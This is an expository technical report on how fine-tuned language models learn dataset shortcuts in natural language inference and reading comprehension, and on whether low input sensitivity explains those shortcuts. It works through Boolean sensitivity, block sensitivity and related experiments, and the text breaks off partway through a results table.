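# Shortcut heuristics in fine-tuned language models as low-sensitivity solutions

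## Language inference, reading comprehension and shortcuts

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that predicts a dataset's labels well but is not the rule the dataset's makers wanted to test. Language models readily learn shortcuts, and much of the evidence comes from two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and answering questions about a passage. On both tasks, models have achieved part of their high scores by using surface features of the text, such as the presence of the word "not", rather than by understanding it.

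### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", because the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because the dogs may or may not be puppies chasing a stick.

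*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how crowd workers wrote SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and was asked to write three new captions for it: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Asking for captions of a single scene mostly removes doubt about whether two sentences describe the same thing. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat.

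About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way. For roughly a tenth of the pairs, four more people each gave a new label, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of those cases. The labels are therefore mostly sound, but the data is weak because of the sentences people tend to write when asked to quickly come up with one that is false or one that might be true.

SNLI's captions describe simple visible scenes. To get more varied language, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the three-hypothesis method on ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, government documents, travel guides and fiction. The resulting dataset, MNLI, has about 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so MNLI has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched"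 one from the rest.

In *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) changed how examples were collected. They gave each writer a passage of several sentences and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that a trained model would get wrong. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had five tries in the first round and ten in each of the two later rounds. Other people then checked that the writer's label was right. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model for the next set of writers to fool. ANLI's test sets contain only examples that fooled that round's model and passed the check, so cues those models relied on tend to fail there.

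### Reading comprehension

In extractive reading comprehension, a system must mark the part of a passage that answers a given question. The standard dataset is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. For its first version, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the text.

One SQuAD paragraph on American conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales and, just after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A reader can tell which animals the treaty protected, but the paragraph never gives the treaty's name. If the question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", a system that looks for a name near "1937" will return the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

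That unanswerable question is from SQuAD 2.0. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) describe adding 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, though it contains something that looks like an answer. They reasoned that when every question has an answer, a model only has to pick the span most related to the question, without checking that the text supports it. The scores support this reasoning. On F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, the best model they tried got 85.8 on the old test and 66.3 on the new one, while people got 91.2 and 89.5. Checking that the text supports an answer is close to NLI, with the passage as premise and the proposed answer as hypothesis.

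### Encoders, fine-tuning and prompting

Most of the research on these shortcuts used pretrained encoders. An encoder is a neural network that turns each token in a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the whole text, both before and after the token. The best known encoder is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. They pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals from the surrounding text, which requires no human labeling. BERT came in two sizes, with 110 million and 340 million parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, or weights).

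RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, found that BERT's training had stopped too early, so they trained their version for longer and on about ten times as much text (160 gigabytes instead of 16). They also dropped a side task in which BERT had to guess whether one piece of text followed another. Comparing the two models gives a rough view of what more pretraining does when the architecture stays the same.

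Fine-tuning turns an encoder into a classifier for one task. For NLI, the input is a special token followed by the premise, a separator and the hypothesis. The final vector of the first token, *C*, has 768 entries in the smaller BERT. Fine-tuning adds a matrix *W* with one row for each label, which is only 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights. The model's probabilities for the three labels are softmax(*CW*ᵀ), where softmax rescales three scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Training on labelled pairs then adjusts all the weights, old and new, to raise the probability of the correct label. For SQuAD, fine-tuning instead adds two vectors, which score each token as a possible start or end of the answer.

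In this procedure, the labelled examples are the network's only information about the entailment task, and any rule that gives the right labels on them satisfies the training objective.

Prompting, unlike fine-tuning, does not change a model's weights. The user describes the task in words, and a large language model, trained to continue text, answers by continuing the prompt. The method became prominent with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with an instruction alone ("zero-shot") or with worked examples in the prompt ("few-shot", typically 10 to 100). A prompted model has therefore not been fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of MNLI pairs, though its pretraining data may have included some of them or text with similar patterns.

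GPT-3 did poorly on ANLI in 2020, but prompted models have since caught up with fine-tuned encoders and sometimes passed them. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large models on NLI pairs, using prompts that ended by asking for a one-word answer. On MNLI, the models scored between 67% and 89%, compared with 88% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. On ANLI, the best model scored 78%, while a larger RoBERTa fine-tuned on several NLI datasets, including ANLI, scored 56%.

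### Three kinds of shortcut

NLI datasets reward shortcuts of at least three kinds. The invented pairs below show each one going wrong.

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis | Shortcut's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword: "not" means contradiction | The bakery closes for the day at noon on Sundays. | The bakery is not open on Sunday evenings. | contradiction | entailment |
| Hypothesis alone: a stated purpose means neutral | To buy her sister a present, a woman is saving the coins she earns. | A woman is saving coins to buy a present. | neutral | entailment |
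| Word overlap: a hypothesis made of the premise's words follows from it | The teacher thanked the nurse. | The nurse thanked the teacher. | entailment | neutral |

All of these rules do well on crowdsourced data, probably because workers can write the required sentences with simple edits to the premise. They can negate it to get a false sentence, add a motive it leaves open to get one that might be true, or delete a few words to get a true one. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

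The keyword rule in the table is a simple case of judging by the hypothesis alone. A classifier that never sees the premise can use every word of the hypothesis, as well as its length. Gururangan and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf classifier of this kind, which treats a text as a bag of words and word pairs. It labelled about 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

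### Why an ordinary test set cannot expose them

Researchers usually test a model by splitting one dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. The test set is then "in-distribution", meaning that its examples arose in the same way as the training examples and contain the same cues.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of shortcut learning. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), and all three rules give the same answers on new pictures with the same layout. The network's accuracy fell to chance only when the researchers moved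 the shapes around, which showed that it had learned position.

If *f* is the intended rule and *g* the shortcut, their accuracies on a test set can differ by at most the share of examples on which they give different answers. In crowdsourced data that share can be tiny. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched MNLI's 392,702 training pairs for those to which the word-overlap rule applies, and found 2,158 where the rule gives the right answer and 261 where it does not. A model that followed the rule wherever it applied and judged every other pair correctly would be wrong on less than 0.07% of the training set, an error rate too small to notice in a test score.

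Some shortcuts are easier to detect. A model that looked only at the hypothesis would score about 53% on MNLI, where good models get close to 90%. But the test score can't show how much of a good model's 90% comes from the same cues. A larger test set doesn't help, and neither does a change of topic if the examples are written in the same way. Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier scored 52.3% on MNLI's mismatched genres, almost as high as its 53.9% on the matched ones.

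To tell which rule a model has learned, researchers need examples on which the rules give different answers. They can build a challenge set, a set of test examples in which a particular shortcut gives wrong answers on a known part. The standard one for NLI is HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built to test for reliance on word overlap. But someone has to suspect a shortcut before they can build a challenge set for it. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that people often find such flaws by chance or intuition. They would rather look for them inside the network, but concede that current tools for this are unreliable.

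Building contrast sets requires less advance knowledge of which shortcuts a model uses. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that experts make small edits to ordinary test examples that typically change the correct answer. For example, suppose the premise in the table is edited so that the bakery stays open until midnight on Sundays. The hypothesis, with its "not", is unchanged, but the correct label changes from entailment to contradiction. Any rule that uses only the hypothesis must give both versions the same label, so it gets at least one of them wrong, whichever words it relies on.

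Gardner and colleagues wrote their contrast sets without using a model, because examples chosen to fool one model may reflect that model's quirks. This concern applies to ANLI. They also acknowledge that a contrast set can show that a model has learned the wrong rule but can't prove that it has learned the right one, since no one can write out every possible edit. Challenge sets have the same limitation.

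Some of these shortcuts depend on only part of the input. A rule that looks for "not" ignores every other word, and a hypothesis-only rule ignores the entire premise. If trained networks generally favour functions of low sensitivity, meaning that few single-word changes would alter the output, that might explain why models learn both rules. Word overlap is harder to explain this way because applying it means comparing the words of two whole sentences.

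Larger pretrained models could use shortcuts either less or more than smaller ones. More pretraining might supply enough knowledge of language for a model to favor the intended rule. But Brown and colleagues warned that the potential to exploit accidental correlations grows with the model's expressiveness and the narrowness of its fine-tuning data.

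## How sensitivity to the input is measured, and how sensitive each shortcut is

Testing whether shortcuts are low-sensitivity functions requires a way to count how many changes to an input would alter the output. Computer scientists have long had such a measure for functions of bits, and *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) adapted it to text. The results are clear for rules that use only the hypothesis, fairly clear for keywords and mixed for word overlap.

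### Sensitivity for strings of bits

A Boolean function takes a string of *n* bits and returns one of two outputs. Its sensitivity at an input *x* is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time:

s(f, x) = the number of positions *i* for which f(x) ≠ f(x with bit *i* flipped)

Average sensitivity is the mean of s(f, x) over all 2ⁿ inputs. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) explains that it also equals the sum of the bits' influences, where a bit's influence is the probability that flipping it changes the output at a uniformly random input. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (2009) contrasts it with noise sensitivity, which concerns flipping a random set of bits at once. A third measure, used in *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), is the maximum of s(f, x) over all inputs.

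The average and the maximum can be far apart, as these five functions of five bits show.

| Function | Output is 1 when | Bits it depends on | Average sensitivity | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FIRST | the first bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | all five bits are 1 | 5 | 5/16 ≈ 0.31 | 5 | 0 |
| Majority | at least three bits are 1 | 5 | 1.875 | 3 | 0 |
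| Parity | the number of 1s is odd | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For AND, flipping any bit of 11111 changes the output, so the sensitivity there is 5. At each of the five inputs with a single 0, only flipping the 0 changes the output, so the sensitivity is 1. At the other 26 inputs, the sensitivity is 0. The average is therefore (5 + 5 × 1)/32 = 5/16. Majority is sensitive only at the 20 inputs where the bits split 3 to 2, and at each of these, flipping any of the three majority bits changes the output. Its average sensitivity is therefore (20 × 3)/32 = 1.875.

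AND depends on all five bits and FIRST on only one, yet AND has less than a third of FIRST's average sensitivity. With 20 bits, AND's average sensitivity falls to about 0.00004, while FIRST's is still 1. So a function can have low average sensitivity without being sparse (depending on only a few of its inputs).

A function with small average sensitivity can still be approximated by one that depends on few bits. This result is Friedgut's junta theorem, which *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (2024) describes. For the AND of five bits, the approximation is the constant 0, which gives the right output on 31 of 32 inputs. But the approximation is only good over random inputs, so the two functions will be very different for someone who cares about the one remaining input or builds a test set full of inputs like it.

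FIRST shows the opposite mismatch. It is as sparse as a non-constant function can be, but every input has a bit that changes the output when flipped. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that any transformer, given long enough strings, has an input where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The theory predicts that transformers should be effectively unable to learn FIRST, yet they learn it at practical lengths in the paper's experiments. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) points out that older theoretical bounds were also too pessimistic about FIRST. A network's success with a sparse rule is therefore not necessarily evidence of a bias toward low sensitivity.

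Some formal models of shortcuts make the shortcut less sensitive than the correct rule by design. In one of the artificial datasets in *Complexity Matters* (2024), the correct label is the parity of one group of bits and the shortcut is the parity of a smaller group, which usually agrees with it. A parity of *k* bits has sensitivity *k* on every input, so this shortcut is both sparser and less sensitive than the correct rule, which need not be true of real shortcuts.

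Sensitivity matters for shortcuts because ordinary training data provide little evidence about it. A dataset can show that flipping one bit changes the label only if it contains two examples, or neighbours, that differ in just that bit. With 30 bits there are about a billion possible inputs, so in a random sample the size of MNLI's training set, only about one example in 90 would have a neighbour. Gardner and colleagues argue that a low-sensitivity function can then fit the sample perfectly even if the true function is highly sensitive, and that a learner biased towards simple functions may well learn the low-sensitivity one. Contrast sets help because they supply some of the missing neighbours.

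### From bits to words

Words are not equally likely, and most random substitutions turn a sentence into nonsense. Hahn and colleagues therefore let a language model fill the gap with words that fit, and measure how much the output varies. Take a text *x*, a function *f* with outputs between −1 and 1, and a set *P* of word positions. The subset sensitivity is the variance of the output when the words in *P* are resampled and the rest of the text stays fixed:

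s(f, x, P) = Var( f(X) | X agrees with x outside P )

For a single random bit, this gives the same count as before. If flipping the bit changes the output, *f* is −1 or 1 with equal probability and the variance is 1. Otherwise, the variance is 0.

Their examples are two favourable film reviews. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", they resampled the second word ten times with XLNet, a pretrained model that can predict words at any position. The replacements included words like "brilliant", "stylish" and "charming". A RoBERTa model fine-tuned to classify reviews scored every version +1, so the subset sensitivity is 0.0. The word "boring" could lower the score, but XLNet is unlikely to produce it here because people rarely write "a boring, witty, seductive movie".

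The second review is "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior". Here the replacements for "funny" ranged from "bleak" and "small", which both scored −1, through "accurate" at −0.2 to "honest" at +1. Hahn and colleagues report a variance of 0.58. (The ten scores as printed, which are rounded, give 0.57.)

One word at a time is not enough, because changing a whole phrase can do what changing any single word in it cannot. Block sensitivity allows for this. It divides the text into separate blocks, adds up their subset sensitivities, and takes the division with the largest total:

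bs(f, x) = max over all partitions P₁, …, Pₖ of s(f, x, P₁) + … + s(f, x, Pₖ)

Each block contributes at most 1, so block sensitivity roughly counts the separate places where a plausible rewrite could change the answer. The first review has a block sensitivity of 0.93, since rewriting most of it at once can produce "a farce of ideas squanders this movie". The second has 1.88, since changes in three separate places can each turn it negative, such as replacing "funny" with "bleak" or "behavior" with "movies".

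Entailment inputs have more places where a change flips the label. One of their examples comes from RTE, an NLI dataset with two labels, entailment and non-entailment. The premise reports that Apple executives attacked Steve Jobs, who resigned from the company a few weeks later, and the hypothesis is "Steve Jobs worked for Apple". They found five sensitive blocks, two in the premise and three in the hypothesis. Naming someone else in the premise or changing "Apple" to "Google" in the hypothesis breaks the entailment. RTE was among the most sensitive of the 15 tasks they surveyed.

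These numbers are estimates that depend on two models. XLNet proposes the replacements, and a strong fine-tuned model provides labels in place of the correct ones. Using a model for the labels seems fairly safe, because when people labelled the resampled texts, the sensitivities correlated with the originals at 0.85 for film reviews and 0.91 for RTE. Trying every possible block is feasible only for short texts, so Hahn and colleagues tried a limited selection. On 20 short reviews where they could check the effect, this lowered the average sensitivity from 1.59 to 1.35 but barely changed which reviews came out as more sensitive.

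### Keywords

Hahn and colleagues measured the sensitivity of tasks, not of shortcuts. The calculations for each shortcut below were made for this report from the definitions, and they treat each shortcut as an exact rule.

In their analysis of SNLI, Gardner and colleagues represent an example as a list of yes-or-no features, one for each of 28,000 vocabulary words, recording whether the word is present. On that representation, the rule that a hypothesis containing "not" contradicts its premise is the function FIRST. It copies one of the 28,000 features and has a sensitivity of 1 everywhere.

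A network, however, receives a sequence of tokens, and "not" could be at any position. In terms of word positions, the rule is an OR, which gives "contradiction" if the first word is "not", or the second, and so on. OR is AND with the 0s and 1s exchanged, so it has the same sensitivities. In a ten-word hypothesis without "not", changing any one of the ten words to "not" would change the output, so the sensitivity is 10. The sensitivity is 1 if the hypothesis contains exactly one "not", and 0 if it contains two or more.

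Resampling in context reduces that 10 to nearly zero. Suppose a language model would put "not" at a given position once in a thousand tries. If *q* is that probability and the outputs are −1 and 1, the variance is 4q(1 − q), or about 0.004, and ten positions add up to 0.04. The total can be larger if the hypothesis already has a "not" where other words would fit equally well. If resampling that position brings back "not" half the time, that position contributes the full 1. Longer blocks leave more room for a negation, but the total stays small as long as negations are rare in the replacements.

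So the keyword rule has low average sensitivity under both ways of counting, but it depends on few inputs only if the features are word types.

### Rules that use only the hypothesis

A hypothesis-only rule has the form *g*(*h*), where *h* is the hypothesis. For any *g* and any choice of features, resampling words of the premise cannot change the rule's output, so every block of premise words has a subset sensitivity of exactly zero. In the Steve Jobs example, such a rule's output would not change when either of the two sensitive blocks in the premise was resampled.

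A rule that ignores the premise can still be highly sensitive to the hypothesis. For example, a rule that checks whether the number of hypothesis words starting with a vowel is odd is a parity, and about as sensitive as a rule can be. Nobody would expect a network to learn that rule from SNLI. Hahn and colleagues prove a limit for the simple classifiers that researchers have used. If a classifier averages features that are each computed from *k* neighbouring words, and bases its output on that average, its block sensitivity is at most 2L²C²k². Here *C* is the largest size a feature vector can have and *L* is how steeply the output responds to the average. A longer hypothesis does not raise this limit.

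A network trained on whole pairs does not necessarily ignore the premise, even if it could have done well on its training data by ignoring it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise to change the correct label while keeping the hypothesis the same. As with a contrast set, a hypothesis-only rule cannot get both versions right.

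A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on full pairs got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right, but only 42% of those where the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. Cues for "neutral" in the hypothesis may have misled it there, but entailment is also a demanding label, since the premise must support every detail of the hypothesis. Either way, a hypothesis-only rule at best partly describes this model.

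### Word overlap

The overlap rule predicts entailment when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Write Mⱼ = 1 if the *j*-th hypothesis word occurs anywhere in the premise, and 0 otherwise. For a hypothesis of *m* words the rule is then an AND:

O(p, h) = M₁ AND M₂ AND … AND Mₘ

McCoy and colleagues define the rule only for pairs with full overlap. To make it a complete function, we assume that it gives "not entailment" for all other pairs. One of their examples has the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" and a hypothesis that swaps the two nouns. The table adds three hypotheses for the same premise.

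| Hypothesis | Words missing from the premise | Overlap rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors visited the lawyer. | none | entailment | entailment |
| The lawyer visited the doctors. | none | entailment | not entailment |
| Some doctors visited the lawyer. | "some" | not entailment | entailment |
| The doctors visited the judge. | "judge" | not entailment | not entailment |

All five match indicators are 1 on the swapped pair, and AND is most sensitive at that input. Replacing any of the five hypothesis words with a word from outside the premise changes the output, as does replacing "doctors", "visited" or "lawyer" in the premise. Replacing one "the" in the premise doesn't change the output, because the other still provides a match, but replacing both does. Eight of the ten words therefore matter individually, and the two "the"s in the premise matter together, so the swapped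 pair has nine separate blocks that can each change the output, compared with five in the much longer Steve Jobs example.

Those nine are possible changes, and block sensitivity weights each one by how much the output varies. If a resampled block preserves the full match with probability *r*, the variance of the output is 4r(1 − r). With r = 0.1, nine blocks contribute about 3.2, well above either film review. With r = 0.01, they contribute less than 0.4, even though 99 of every 100 replacements would change the answer. The contribution falls because variance is low when nearly all the plausible versions of a text get the same output, even if the original text is the exception.

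Averaged over a dataset, the overlap rule is not very sensitive. McCoy and colleagues found full overlap in only 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs. When two or more different hypothesis words are missing from the premise, no single replacement can switch the rule's output to "entailment". Most pairs should be in this group, just as most inputs to AND have two or more zeros, so flipping one bit doesn't change the output.

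However, the rule's characteristic mistake, ignoring word order, has little to do with sensitivity. The rule gives the same answer for all 60 possible orders of the hypothesis's five words (ignoring capitals). Swapping "doctors" and "lawyer" is one replacement of a two-word block, and a language model resampling those two positions would rarely produce it. So a rule that takes word order into account can have almost the same block sensitivity as one that does not, and a preference for low sensitivity would do little to steer a network toward the rule that ignores word order.

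The overlap rule is more sensitive than the correct rule to some changes. Changing "The doctors" to "Some doctors" in the table's first hypothesis changes the overlap rule's answer but not the correct answer.

Hypothesis-only rules ignore the premise, so the low-sensitivity account fits them fully in that respect. It also fits keyword rules well, though this depends on what counts as an input. It fits the word-overlap rule only in part. That rule has low average sensitivity, but it compares every word of the hypothesis with the premise and is highly sensitive on the pairs where it predicts entailment.

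This conclusion could change with a different choice of features. If a pretrained encoder already computes the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise, the overlap rule depends on a single number and looks as simple as a keyword rule. Hahn and colleagues similarly conjecture that pretraining builds highly sensitive operations into the encoder and that fine-tuning adds a low-sensitivity classifier on top. But an encoder might equally have a feature for who did what to whom, which would make the correct rule look simple too. Unless we can say beforehand which features a network has, almost any rule it learns can be described as a low-sensitivity function of some set of features. Gardner and colleagues call the choice of simple features "somewhat arbitrary", though they consider word types an uncontroversial one.

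### Changes a model should and should not ignore

A good model should change its answer when an edit changes the correct answer and keep it otherwise, so low sensitivity is not a fault in itself.

| | The model's answer changes | The model's answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The correct answer changes** | what a good model does, if the new answer is right | undersensitivity |
| **The correct answer stays the same** | oversensitivity | what a good model does, if the old answer was right |

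Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, looked for errors of the first kind, where a model keeps its answer when it should not. They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD 2.0, took questions that it answered, and replaced names in them with other names of the same type. An edit counted as a success if BERT gave the same answer with a higher probability. For example, one paragraph describes how the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. It gave the same answer with 99% probability when "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question.

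With their largest search, Welbl and colleagues found such an edit for 54.7% of the questions that BERT answered, and for 34.5% with RoBERTa. Some of these edits were not fair tests. In a sample of successful edits that they checked by hand, 84% of the name swaps called for a different answer or none. The rates are also closer to a maximum than to an average, because the search could try up to 7,680 versions of a question and needed only one to work. BERT therefore often ignores at least one possible edit to a question, but this doesn't mean it ignores half of all edits.

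Welbl and colleagues also connected these blind spots to shortcuts by training a smaller BERT on questions whose paragraph contained only one candidate answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "how many" question. Picking out the number then always gives the right answer, so the model can ignore the rest of the question. On paragraphs with several numbers, this model had an F1 score of 48.0, compared with 80.5 for a model whose training and test data had the same mix. Adding altered, unanswerable questions to the biased training data raised the score to 58.9. Training on edits that change the correct answer thus made the model less dependent on the shortcut, but closed only a third of the gap.

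A model that relies on a shortcut is oversensitive to the cue as well as undersensitive to most of the text. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) describes tests that add a tautology to the end of every MNLI hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label. Adding "and false is not true" puts a "not" into the hypothesis, so a pure keyword rule switches to "contradiction". Adding "and true is true" usually introduces words that the premise lacks, so a pure overlap rule stops predicting "entailment". *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) attributes to shortcuts many cases in which small changes to a problem disrupt a model's reasoning.

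Less sensitivity seems to be better when an edit should not affect the output. *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-context Learning* (2022) reports that in prompted models, greater sensitivity to the wording of the instructions or the order of the examples is associated with lower accuracy.

Oversensitivity includes adversarial brittleness, where a model fails after a small edit that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Hahn and colleagues distinguish this from the high sensitivity of a task. An adversarial example may be a single odd neighbour of a normal text, possibly one that nobody would write. A task is highly sensitive when many ordinary neighbours of a text have a different correct answer from the text itself. A model can therefore be brittle on a task of low sensitivity, and a model that handles a highly sensitive task well must often change its answer in response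 to small edits.

### Do dataset cues lower a task's sensitivity?

If cues make a label predictable from a few words, changing the other words should affect the label less. Hahn and colleagues therefore expect cues to lower a task's sensitivity, but they did not measure this effect.

For functions of random bits, a version of their expectation follows from standard facts (the derivation is not in their paper). Every Boolean function with outputs −1 and 1 is a weighted sum of parities, one for each subset of the bits, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. Average sensitivity is the average size of those subsets, with the squared weights as probabilities. If both outputs are equally common and no single bit helps to predict the output, the empty subset and all the one-bit subsets have weight zero. The remaining subsets each contain at least two bits, so the average sensitivity is at least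 2.

A balanced function with an average sensitivity below 2 must have a single-bit cue. Majority, for example, has an average sensitivity of 1.875, and when its first bit is 1, its output is 1 with probability 11/16. Gardner and colleagues use the name "competency problem" for a task in which no single feature predicts the label, and they argue that language understanding should be tested on such tasks. Only parity is a competency problem in the five-bit table. The result assumes independent random bits, which text does not consist of. A function can also have a cue and still be very sensitive to its other inputs.

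No one appears to have measured the effect on real datasets. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (2023) applies Hahn and colleagues' measure to MNLI and RTE, but does so to compare ways of prompting. The measure may also be unsuitable. Gardner and colleagues point out that a language model will generate the kinds of sentence that crowd workers failed to write, such as entailed hypotheses containing "not". Resampling with the model therefore measures the sensitivity of the underlying task and overstates that of the biased dataset.

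They measured how often people's edits changed the label in two datasets, and whether the edits removed single-word cues. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, 43% of the edits involving the median word changed the answer, and most of the cues disappeared from the edited questions. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label, the edited texts had about as many cues as the originals. This agrees with their theoretical result that edits remove cues when they change the label about half the time. However, these measurements depend on which edits people chose to make, and don't show how sensitive either task was to begin with.

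The closest test of the expectation examines trained models instead of tasks. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) took pairs that a model had labelled as something other than neutral (or, in RTE, as entailment), replaced each premise with one from a random other example, and counted how often the model's label changed. This measures sensitivity to the whole premise as one block. The label should almost always change, since two unrelated sentences are neutral, and a hand check of 50 pairs per dataset found no exceptions in MNLI or RTE. A model that used only the hypothesis would score 0%, because its label would never change.

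When the researchers replaced the premise with a random one, fine-tuned models changed their answer 97% to 100% of the time on RTE, but only 47% to 82% of the time on MNLI. The hypothesis alone reveals more about the label on MNLI, where the best hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label by 26 points, compared with about 10 on RTE. This is consistent with cues lowering sensitivity to the premise, though RTE also has far less training data. SQuAD 2.0 is an exception, because models that saw only part of the input did very well, yet models trained on the full input changed their answer at least 97% of the time when the researchers swapped that input. Elazar and colleagues note that the test can miss reliance on word overlap. A model that uses this shortcut can get a nearly perfect score because a random premise seldom contains the words of the hypothesis.

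They then took the large version of Google's T5, one of the weaker models on MNLI, and retrained it with randomly paired sentences labelled neutral added to the training data. The retrained model changed its answer for 99.7% of the swapped premises, up from 71.5%. Its accuracy on MNLI's ordinary development set stayed at 89.3%.

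## Evidence that trained networks favour low-sensitivity functions

Low sensitivity can help explain why networks learn shortcuts, but only if networks have a general bias towards low-sensitivity functions. Proofs and experiments both support such a bias for functions of bits. There is less evidence for language, and most of it concerns how hard different tasks are rather than which of two rules a network learns when both fit the data.

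### A limit for classifiers that average local features

The limit of 2L²C²k² on block sensitivity concerns classifiers that average feature vectors, each computed from a window of *k* neighbouring words. For a text of *n* words, the output is

f(x) = h( (1/n) × the sum of the window vectors )

Hahn and colleagues prove the bound by considering a block of *b* words in a text of length *n*. Each word lies in at most *k* windows, so rewriting the block alters at most *kb* windows. No window vector is longer than *C*, so each altered vector moves by at most 2C and the average moves by at most 2Ckb/n. The output function *h* changes by at most *L* per unit of movement, so the output changes by at most 2LCkb/n. A variance is half the mean squared difference between two independent random draws, so the block's subset sensitivity is at most 2L²C²k²b²/n². The values of b² sum to at most n² over all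 the blocks, so the total is at most 2L²C²k², which does not depend on the text length.

A longer text has room for more blocks, but each word then counts for less in the average. If *k*, *L* and *C* are all 1, the limit is 2, just above the value of 1.88 for the review "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior". Larger weights or wider windows raise the limit. To match the parity of *n* bits, which has sensitivity *n* everywhere, the product *LCk* must be at least √(n/2).

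The limit applies to averaged word vectors, classifiers based on short word sequences, and convolutional networks that average their features. It does not apply to LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text one word at a time and update a memory at each step, so they can compute parity by storing a single bit.

### LSTMs and random functions

LSTMs are biased towards low-sensitivity functions even before training. Hahn and colleagues gave LSTMs random weights and treated each network as a yes-or-no function of seven bits. These networks had consistently lower block sensitivity than functions drawn uniformly at random, which average close to 4.5. The result held with either 128 or 256 hidden units and with two ways of drawing the weights. Low-sensitivity functions therefore take up a larger share of the possible weight settings than of all possible functions.

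To test how sensitivity affects learning, they built functions of 7, 10 and 15 bits with chosen levels of average sensitivity, and trained an LSTM on each for 100,000 steps of 32 examples. With 15 bits, the LSTM sees every possible input about 100 times. It fitted the low-sensitivity functions perfectly, and in fewer steps, but did little better than chance on the high-sensitivity ones even after all 100,000 steps. Training and test examples came from the same complete set of inputs, so the LSTM failed to fit the high-sensitivity functions, an easier task than generalising to new inputs.

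These functions were random apart from their sensitivity, and that matters, because LSTMs learn parity easily.

### Sensitivity and the difficulty of language tasks

Hahn and colleagues estimated sensitivity for 15 language tasks, using at least 150 examples per task and, for most tasks, labels from a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The estimates were similar when a second language model, u-PMLM, generated the replacements instead of XLNet (the correlation was 0.87).

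Simple text classification tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, had low sensitivity, with most texts below 3. RTE, MRPC (deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases) and WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) had the highest average sensitivity. All three were designed to require some reasoning.

The researchers compared these averages with three models' performance on each task. They measured performance as error reduction, the percentage by which a model's error rate is lower than that of always guessing the most common label.

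| Model | How it works | Correlation of sensitivity with error reduction (XLNet) | Same, with u-PMLM |
|---|---|---|---|
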